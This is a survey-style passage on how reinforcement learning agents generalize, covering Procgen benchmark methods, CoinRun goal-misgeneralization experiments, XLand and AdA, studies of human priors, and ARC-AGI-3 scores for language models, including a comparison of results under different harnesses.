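To test the theory on Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels, penalized them for disagreeing and combined them into one. The combined policy beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. An ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO in Maze, but by less. The researchers acknowledged that four policies only crudely represent all the rules that might be true. They had also picked games with large generalization gaps.

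When PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. An agent that had learned nothing would have stayed at the random score, so the drop suggests that PPO had become confident in moves that were wrong for the new mazes and kept making them.

### Looking inside a CoinRun network

All of these explanations are about what a network has learned, but most of the evidence for them comes from scores. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) looked inside a network trained on CoinRun for features, meaning patterns of activity that respond to something a person can recognize, such as an enemy or a coin.

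The researchers checked their understanding of the features by editing the network and observing which hazards then caused the agent to fail. This is stronger evidence than a picture of what a feature responds to, because it tests a prediction about the agent's behavior.

The researchers noticed that their results depended on CoinRun's generated levels, and proposed a "diversity hypothesis": networks should become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. As evidence, they measured how interpretability was related to generalization. A link is plausible because an agent trained on a hundred levels can rely on any detail that identifies the level, while an agent trained on thousands needs to recognize enemies and pits. However, the evidence comes from a single game, and an association doesn't show that recognizable features cause an agent to generalize.

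Recognizing what a feature detects isn't enough to predict how the agent will act. On ordinary levels, one feature in the CoinRun network appeared to detect coins, and the critic appeared to assign value to them, but this didn't show that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested that conclusion in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin. They trained PPO agents for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the far right. An agent needs far fewer levels than that to play new ones of the same kind well. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

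The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over pits, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. It differs from the failures earlier in this section, where the agents' skills didn't carry over to new levels.

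The success rate alone can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a replication with the same number of levels and timesteps, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference could simply reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, since it didn't seek out the coin and ran right past it.

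The network that Hilton and colleagues had studied did the same. When members of Langosco's team ran it on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The comparison isn't perfect, because that network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the slightly different Procgen version.

### What the actor and the critic had learned

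The agents may have been heading for the wall that stands next to the coin in training, rather than for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 test episodes, and every time it ran through and kept going right.

The critic's value estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and fell after it had passed through. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The actor kept moving right even though, by the critic's estimates, it should have stopped at the wall. Although the actor and critic shared a convolutional network, they had learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin.

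PPO uses the critic's estimates only in training, to decide which actions to make more likely. On ordinary levels, moving right brings the agent closer to the wall, so the difference between the two would never have caused a problem.

### A formal definition

It is easy to read a goal into anything that moves, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence. They compare two explanations for the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some goal. The probability of the path is then an average over possible reward functions $R$:

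$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each reward function was beforehand. The other explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, supposes that the agent is a mere device, following an arbitrary rule that links what it sees to what it does. The definition counts a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

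The researchers tested the definition on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The method separates clear cases, but the researchers didn't apply it to CoinRun, where the calculation would be much harder, so their claim about CoinRun agents is based on observing the agents' behavior.

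### How many levels corrected the problem

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents went for the coin much more reliably. In the first version of the experiment, this cut the rate of goal misgeneralization to roughly a third. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

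Agents can learn to find the coin without seeing it all over the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then found coins placed throughout the level.

The problem was harder to fix in a version of Procgen's Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

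In another version, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, so it usually followed color instead of shape. Neither choice is clearly wrong, since nothing in training indicated which property mattered.

The researchers also changed Heist so that keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the hard part. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes they tried to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory.

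### Whether the agents got the goal wrong

One objection to the coin experiment is that the agents hadn't made a mistake. In the training levels, running to the end and getting the coin always earned the same reward, so nothing in those levels showed that the researchers cared about the coin. A person given the same experience might also have kept running. On this view, the flaw was in the training levels rather than the agents.

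Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They write that training left the goal underspecified in their CoinRun and Maze experiments, so misgeneralization was unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happened to be biased toward the intended goal. They suggest it often won't be, because a substitute goal may be easier to recognize, as a direction of movement may be easier to recognize than a coin. The agent may also achieve the substitute more often along the way, as with collecting keys.

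The objection is weaker where training did separate the two goals. In the key-and-chest game, keys earned no reward by themselves, yet agents collected keys they couldn't use. In the maze with the enlarged corner region, agents still relied on location even though going straight to the corner sometimes meant missing the cheese. Agents can therefore learn an imperfect substitute for the intended goal if it works often enough during training.

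A correct reward is therefore not enough to determine what an agent will pursue. CoinRun's reward function was correct, and its designers could easily have prevented the problem by varying the coin's position, but only if they had thought of it. A more complicated game may have many features that coincide with the reward, and nobody can vary all of them. Langosco and colleagues consider this failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

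It may be possible to correct an agent's goal without further rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that first trained on ordinary levels and then continued to learn, without any information about reward, on levels with the coin moved. The paper reports that ACE generalized to the coin. But ACE still needed to see levels in which the coin was not at the end, and a few thousand of these provided information that a hundred thousand ordinary levels had not.

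## Better training methods and more varied environments

In 2016, OpenAI blamed narrow training for agents' inability to handle unfamiliar tasks. To address this, some researchers have since looked for methods that learn more from a fixed number of Procgen levels. Others have built environments with far more variety than Procgen, in some cases with billions of different tasks.

### Learning more from 200 levels

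In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus compared eight methods with PPO, training each agent on 200 levels of one game on the easy setting for 25 million timesteps. The scores below are averages over ten runs, with PPO's score set to 100.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random image filters (Rand-FM) | 87.6 | 78.0 |
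| Selective noise injection (IBAC-SNI) | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixture regularization (Mixreg) | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| Data augmentation (UCB-DrAC) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| Separate actor and critic (DAAC) | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| DAAC with an added objective (IDAAC) | 132.2 | 163.7 |

To calculate such a score, researchers divide a method's result in each game by PPO's result on the same kind of levels, then average over the 16 games. This gives a lot of weight to games that PPO plays badly. In BigFish, for example, PPO averaged 4.3 points on new levels. A method that quadrupled this to 17.2 and only matched PPO in the other 15 games would have an overall score of

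$$\frac{400 + 15 \times 100}{16} \approx 119.$$

On OpenAI's normalized scale, the same improvement would raise the average by only 0.02. A score of 163.7 therefore doesn't mean that an agent played a typical game 64 percent better than PPO.

Most of the methods gained more over PPO on new levels than on training levels, so they kept more of their skill than PPO did when the levels changed. Subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the generalization gap, though, because each column uses its own PPO score as the baseline.

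The random filters are an exception. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, they more than doubled PPO's success rate on a CoinRun level with unfamiliar backgrounds, but agents trained with them on Procgen scored 22 percent below PPO. Procgen's new levels use the same artwork as its training levels, so an agent gains little from learning to ignore colors and may lose information it needs, such as the colors of the keys in Heist.

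### Phasic Policy Gradient

When PPO's actor and critic share a network, the actor can use what the critic learns about the image, but their objectives can interfere, and both must train on the same data the same number of times. *Phasic Policy Gradient* describes OpenAI's attempt to keep the shared learning while avoiding these two problems.

PPG gives the actor and the critic separate networks and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains the actor with PPO and trains the critic separately. In the auxiliary phase, it also trains the actor's network to predict future reward, so that the network picks up useful features, while a penalty discourages changes in the agent's behavior. The quantity to minimize in this phase is

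$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V_t - \hat{V}_t)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)\right]$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction from the actor's network and $\hat{V}_t$ is the target. The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ at the start of the phase, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With OpenAI's settings, PPO did best with three passes over each batch of data. When the researchers varied the actor's training separately, one pass was almost always enough for it. More passes in the auxiliary phase kept helping, up to about six. PPO's extra passes apparently helped mainly by giving the critic more training.

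OpenAI measured PPG only on an unlimited supply of levels. Raileanu and Fergus later showed that it also did well on new levels after training on 200. PPG had the highest training score of the methods they compared, so a large part of its advantage came from learning the games better in general.

This result complicates Raileanu and Fergus's theory that predicting future reward causes overfitting by teaching a network to recognize individual levels. PPG trains the actor's network to make those predictions, and it still generalized well. But DAAC, which trains the actor's network to predict the advantage of each action instead, had a lower training score than PPG and a higher test score, which fits the theory. In further tests on four games, DAAC did worse when the actor's network predicted future reward instead of advantage. Predicting advantage also helped less when the actor and critic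 shared a network.

IDAAC adds a third network that predicts which of two moments in an episode came first. The actor's network learns features that make this prediction as uncertain as possible, so that they don't encode how much of a level remains. This raised the average by 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

### Choosing levels and altering images

PPO normally trains on levels in random order. Prioritized Level Replay, which Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, picks the levels that an agent seems to have the most left to learn from. It records how wrong the critic's predictions were the last time the agent played each level and replays levels with large errors more often. It also returns to levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, because their records go out of date.

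When trained on the same 200 levels, PLR scored 28 percent above PPO on new levels and 7 percent above it on the training levels. OpenAI had found that a varied set of levels can act as a curriculum without anyone designing one. PLR's results suggest that deliberately choosing which levels to train on helps further.

Combining successful methods doesn't always improve results further. *Syllabus* (2024) describes adding PLR to PPG on ten Procgen games. With PPG's default settings, the combination did worse than PPG with randomly chosen levels. When the researchers tripled the number of passes for training the critic, the combination caught up but did no better. They suspected that PLR had been ranking levels by the errors of a poorly trained critic.

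Data augmentation is harder to use with PPO than in image recognition. PPO compares an action's probability before and after an update, which makes little sense if the agent chose the action after seeing one image but trains on an altered version. UCB-DrAC therefore applies PPO's usual objective only to the original images and adds a penalty when the actor or the critic responds differently to an altered copy. The best kind of alteration varies from game to game, so the method tries several and favors those that have recently led to higher rewards. UCB-DrAC scored about 40 percent above PPO on new levels.

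### Planning with a learned model

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) tested whether agents generalize better when they can plan. It used MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The model predicts rewards, the total reward still to come and the likely actions for several steps ahead, but it doesn't need to predict what the screen will look like. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing its next action.

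The researchers trained agents on 500 levels per game on the hard setting, for 30 million frames. These are the average normalized scores on new levels:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to recognize which frames belong together | 0.63 |
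| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future features | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement from 0.36 to 0.50 came from learning a model, even when the agent didn't plan with it. The last three rows add self-supervision, in which the network learns from its observations as well as from reward. To see what this contributed, the researchers turned the network's internal predictions back into images. In Chaser, plain MuZero recorded the character's current position precisely but couldn't predict it five steps ahead. With image reconstruction, it could.

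Plain MuZero slightly outscored a combination of UCB-DrAC and PLR that had trained for 200 million frames. However, this comparison only accounts for experience, and MuZero does far more computing per frame because it searches before each move and repeatedly searches again from situations it has already met.

Anand and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. Self-supervision hardly improved the test score with ten levels, but improved it a lot with 100 or more. Among agents that played their training levels equally well, those with self-supervision generally did better on new levels. A better method could therefore get more out of varied levels, but it couldn't make up for having almost no variety.

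### Exploring beyond the best route

An agent may also generalize poorly because it explores too little of its training levels. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same edge. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. An agent that goes straight along the edge in training learns very little about the squares it must cross in the test.

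The researchers compared two agents that store a separate value for every action on every square. The agents don't use neural networks, so they can't fail by learning the wrong visual features. One agent explored by occasionally taking a random action, while the other favored actions it had rarely tried. Both soon played the training task perfectly, but only the second reliably learned the best route from the new starting point.

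To apply this idea to Procgen, the researchers developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble, or EDE. It gives a Q-network several final parts that each estimate future reward. Strong disagreement among them suggests that the agent has too little experience of a situation. During training, EDE chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\sigma(s,a)$ measures the disagreement, and $\varphi$ controls how strongly the agent favors exploration.

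Rewards can also be uncertain because the agent can't tell which level it is on, and repeating the same situation won't remove that uncertainty. EDE therefore has each part of the network predict a range of possible rewards, to separate this uncertainty from the kind caused by a lack of experience. Agents that explored based on both kinds of uncertainty did much worse on new levels.

On the easy setting, EDE's interquartile mean score was more than twice that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. EDE also beat IDAAC on this measure, but the two were about level on the ordinary average. OpenAI could not explain why Rainbow, another value-based method, was so inconsistent on Procgen. EDE's results suggest that poor exploration is one reason such methods had struggled. EDE needs more computation because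 its network has to produce several sets of estimates.

### The 2020 Procgen competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov et al., 2021) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference. The competition had 545 registered participants, and the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions. Each agent had only 8 million timesteps and two hours on one graphics processor to learn a game.

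Ten teams reached the final round, which used Procgen's 16 public games and four hidden ones: Caterpillar, Gem Journey, Hovercraft and Safe Zone. One track let agents train on unlimited levels, and the other limited them to 200 levels per game. In both tracks, the organizers tested agents on 1,000 random levels of each game and counted each team's best result from three attempts.

| Entry | Base method | Unlimited levels | 200 levels |
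|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.670 | 0.529 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.734 | 0.445 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.692 | 0.369 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.370 | 0.200 |

TRI, the team from Toyota Research Institute, won both tracks. Trained on 200 levels, its agent scored three times as high as the PPO baseline, and higher than the baseline trained on unlimited levels. A shortage of levels was therefore only part of the baseline's problem. But TRI's score was still about a fifth lower with 200 levels than with unlimited levels, so variety mattered even for the best method.

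Agents that learned quickly didn't always generalize well. Joao Schapke's agent came second with unlimited training levels but eighth with 200. The MSRL team rose from seventh to second without changing the basic PPO algorithm. It tuned PPO's settings and the size of the network, and added L2 regularization. It found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout. As in the Retro Contest, a carefully tuned standard method beat many entries that were more elaborate.

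Some simple changes helped. A contestant called ttom improved PPO by widening the network and averaging the feature maps from its last convolutional layer. Trumpp and colleagues studied a very similar change in 2025, after the agent played well despite a programming mistake that had removed most of the connections in the layer after the last convolutional one.

The hidden games didn't test whether practice at one game, such as StarPilot, would help an agent learn another, such as Hovercraft. Teams submitted code without any trained networks, and the organizers used it to train a new agent on each game. This prevented teams from fitting their methods to the 16 known games, a kind of overfitting that the original Atari test had also tried to prevent.

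### Recent scores and incompatible tests

Procgen has no agreed record because researchers use the benchmark in different ways. The scores from IDAAC in 2021 and EDE in 2023 are still useful reference points for 200 easy levels. IDAAC's score of 163.7 is relative to PPO, so it can't be compared with averages on OpenAI's normalized scale.

Anand and colleagues' 2021 score of 0.64 is high for 500 hard levels, but newer results can be hard to compare with it, even with the same number of levels. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses 500 levels, but it includes only eight of the games and trains for 50 million timesteps. Trumpp and colleagues used 1,000 levels for the hard setting and trained for 100 million timesteps.

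Even papers that use 200 easy levels score agents differently. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single test at the end of training, with levels drawn from the game's full range. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) tests agents only on levels outside the training set. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* does the same, then divides each score by PPO's. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses 100 easy levels and 100 hard ones, and its main scores come from the levels the agents trained on, so they measure how well a method learns but not how well it generalizes.

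How an agent picks its actions during testing can affect its score as much as the training method does. It can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari tried both on the same agents, trained for 8 million timesteps on 200 easy levels. In Miner, agents that sampled their actions averaged 5.93 points on new levels, about five times the score from random button presses. When they always took the most likely action, they averaged 0.60, about half the random score. In FruitBot, always taking the most likely action scored higher, 25.79 against 22.89.

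The competition team Gamma had run into the same problem in 2020. Its agents got stuck in one place if they always took the most likely action, but died too soon if they sampled actions at random. The team got better scores in every game by favoring the more likely actions more strongly without ruling out the others.

Keshari also examined the code behind twelve Procgen studies. Eleven of the studies tested agents on new levels. All eleven drew actions at random for PPO-type agents, but nine didn't set this explicitly in the code that ran the test. Six reported test scores as a running average collected while the agent was still learning, so the scores don't describe any one finished agent.

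Ordinary PPO still generalizes poorly. Keshari trained agents on Heist for 25 million timesteps, and their score on the training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. Their score on new levels was no better than chance at 8 million timesteps and did not improve with more training.

### New towers and a real robot hand

Procgen's levels vary, but its games are all fairly simple and two-dimensional. In 2019, the game-engine company Unity released Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game in which an agent climbs a generated tower of up to 100 floors. The floors differ in layout, puzzles and appearance, and they get harder as the agent climbs. Unity ran a contest that scored agents on towers they had not seen. Alex Nichol, lead author on the Sonic benchmark paper, won with an agent that climbed an average of 19.4 floors.

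Nichol first trained a network to imitate recordings of human play, then improved it with PPO. He replaced PPO's usual bonus for varied actions with a penalty for differing too much from the imitated policy. His agent could handle unfamiliar towers, but its success doesn't show that varied levels and a reward are enough for generalization, because it had also learned from human play.

OpenAI also varied the physics of a task. In October 2019, it announced that a robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube using a network trained with PPO entirely in simulation. A standard solving algorithm worked out the moves, and the network controlled the fingers. Since no simulation matches a real hand exactly, OpenAI trained the network under many conditions, varying the friction and the size of the cube, for example. A method called automatic domain randomization started with a single set of conditions and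 widened the range as the network improved.

The network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. On the real hand, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo, but only 20 percent of the time with the hardest scrambles, which took 26. Networks trained under a wider range of conditions did better on the real hand.

The network also had a memory, and its performance improved over its first few moves with the cube. After a disturbance, it slowed down and then recovered. OpenAI took this as a sign that the network had learned to adapt to its conditions. The result supports the idea that varied training can prepare an agent for a setting it has never seen, although all the variation was within a single task.

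### From 45 tasks to billions

Training on different tasks is a more direct test of OpenAI's 2016 plan. Anand and colleagues tried this with Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded 77 percent of the time on those tasks, but only 18 percent of the time on new ones without further practice.

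Fine-tuning the agent on the new tasks for 10 million timesteps raised its success rate to 77 percent. Its earlier training also helped it learn them faster than an agent that started from scratch, but the researchers still described the transfer as weak. Self-supervision, which had worked very well on new Procgen levels, brought no clear improvement on new tasks. The researchers suggested that the hardest part may have been finding out what earned a reward in each new task, which a better model of the robot's world would not reveal.

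Forty-five tasks may be too few. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world where a generator creates the terrain, the objects and the goals. A goal might be to bring two objects together or to stay out of another player's sight. Each agent received a description of its goal, so it did not have to infer it from the reward alone. Agents in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained for 200 billion timesteps, a thousand times as many as in Procgen's standard test.

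DeepMind reported that these agents earned some reward in every generated test task except a handful that people couldn't do either. But earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well. The agents could also take part in games that people had designed, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. In unfamiliar situations, they often seemed to experiment, moving objects around until they happened to reach the goal. With 30 minutes of further training, they could adapt to some complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn in that time.

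*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's successor to these agents, AdA, which learned to adapt without further training of its network. In AdA's version of XLand, tasks can have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task and has to remember what it discovered in earlier ones. DeepMind trained it on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, using a form of Prioritized Level Replay to choose tasks of suitable difficulty.

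AdA improved on new tasks within a few attempts, about as fast as human players. Its results got better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer range of training tasks. These results fit OpenAI's 2016 assumption much better than Meta-World's do. They also show that more tasks alone weren't enough, because AdA also needed a memory, a large network and a way to choose suitable tasks. However, all of its new tasks took place in XLand, with familiar kinds of objects and the same controls, so we can't infer from these results whether AdA could learn a Sonic level any faster than a beginner.

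Matthews, Beukman and colleagues found similar benefits in *Kinetix* (2025), where they trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks in which it controlled the motors and thrusters of simple machines. The agent solved some human-designed tasks it had never practiced. After fine-tuning, it did much better than agents trained from scratch and solved some tasks that those agents never learned. This is close to what OpenAI had hoped for from Universe, but the tasks all share one physics simulator, the same basic parts and the same form of goal.

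## Agents that start from a pretrained language model

The agents in OpenAI's benchmarks started with none of the prior knowledge that people bring to a new game. Perhaps this lack explains their poor generalization more than a shortage of levels or weak training methods does. A pretrained language model gains plenty of this knowledge by learning to predict large amounts of text before any training by reward, so agents built on such models offer a way to test this explanation.

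### How people play without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much human players depend on what they already know. They built a platform game with ladders, spikes and an enemy, in which the player has to take a key to a door. The only reward comes at the end. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or the shortest route. They recruited 120 new players online for each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal.

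| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders became plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures hid where the player could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
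| All of these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Players knew what to do because they recognized a key and a door. In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key first, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the key and door were colored blocks. Basic expectations mattered even more, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

With all of the cues hidden, players wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay, so the 20-minute average may understate how hard this version was. Many players said they could finish it only by memorizing it. OpenAI's agents also relied on memorization when they were trained on small sets of levels.

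### How much of the human advantage this explains

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people and agents on a smaller one. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 actions on average. Another forty needed about 6,500 on a version with unfamiliar textures. An agent with a bonus for exploring needed about 4 million on either version.

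Comparing a person with an untrained agent, as the Sonic benchmark does, is therefore partly a test of prior knowledge. But knowing what things look like explains only part of the difference. People needed about 1,300 times fewer actions than the agent in the ordinary version and about 600 times fewer with unfamiliar textures. Even if people were slowed elevenfold, as in the larger game, they would keep most of that advantage.

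The players still knew other useful things, for example that games have goals and that the left arrow key usually moves a character left. The researchers also made a version with hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. We can't tell from the experiment how much of people's remaining advantage came from such knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

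Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a robot was supposed to reach a princess, went straight to her and ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it stumbled on rewards hidden elsewhere.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of games that nobody could have played before. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as abstract, turn-based environments that avoid language and outside knowledge. They rely only on "core knowledge," meaning basic concepts such as the concept of an object, which Dubey and colleagues had found most important. Knowing from books that keys open doors therefore helps little in these games.

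According to *Schema* (2026), each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organizers use for official tests, and 55 private ones for a competition. Unlike in XLand, a player has to work out the goal as well as the rules and the controls.

People solved all of the games without instructions. That means some players solved each one, not that every player did.

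The score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. If an agent completes the first $k$ of a game's $L$ levels, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot \min\left(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l}$$

where $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took. Later levels count for more. An agent can make up for a slow level with a fast one, but its score can't exceed what it would get for completing the same levels at human speed.

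Suppose an agent completes three of a game's five levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Each completed level then earns a quarter of its weight, and the score is

$$\frac{(1+2+3) \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = 0.10.$$

An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score only 10 percent. An agent could score about 63 percent either by completing every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline or by playing some games perfectly and failing at others.

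### From below 1 percent to 62.7 percent

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the most capable models of the time all scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37 percent. After rescoring in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.50 percent.

The public games have about seven levels each, and completing the first of seven at human speed earns a score of 3.6 percent. An average below 1 percent therefore suggests that the models couldn't match people even on the first level of most games.

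Scores then rose quickly. The next three results in the table below are from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto. The Claude Opus 5 result is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the latest is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Official score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, as rescored in April 2026 | 0.50 |
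| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 |

The Foundation tests these models through the companies' public interfaces, so their networks don't change during a game. Whatever a model learns about the rules has to go into its notes or reasoning. Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. OpenAI's Sonic agents, by contrast, adapted by fine-tuning their networks.

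### Why 99.9 percent is a different result

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out the action it chooses and determines what information it keeps between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that a company built for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

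Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter and 54.8 percent with the Standard harness at the same reasoning setting. The model was the same, so the difference is what it gained from a better memory. Its best score at any reasoning setting with the Standard harness was 62.7 percent, while its lowest with the Provider Adapter was 96.7 percent.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged making the same mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives 62.7 against 7.8 percent as the fair comparison.

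Sol had also done better with more memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described tests in which Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article compares this with the official score of 7.8 percent, a fivefold difference. OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

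François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and were not designed for ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9 percent score is therefore legitimate, but it measures what Astra can do with its maker's own tools, while the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions.

In the Provider Adapter runs, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and describes the baseline as the median among those who completed the level. In March, however, The Decoder had described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players.

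In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, a reinforcement learning agent needed over a thousand times as many actions as a person to finish an unfamiliar game. Astra needed about half as many actions as people, but it was tested on turn-based puzzles. Unlike Sonic, those puzzles don't test fast reactions.

### What else has changed since 2018

Prior knowledge was not enough by itself, since the models that scored below 1 percent in March had also learned from enormous amounts of text. The companies have not explained what improved between March and September, and today's agents differ from OpenAI's early ones in ways other than prior knowledge.

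A language model may have read about a game before playing it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 role-playing game that fans have documented in detail online. The same model scored only 7.8 percent on the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. The two tests differ in many other ways, and OpenAI may have used a different harness, but finishing a well-documented game is weak evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar one.

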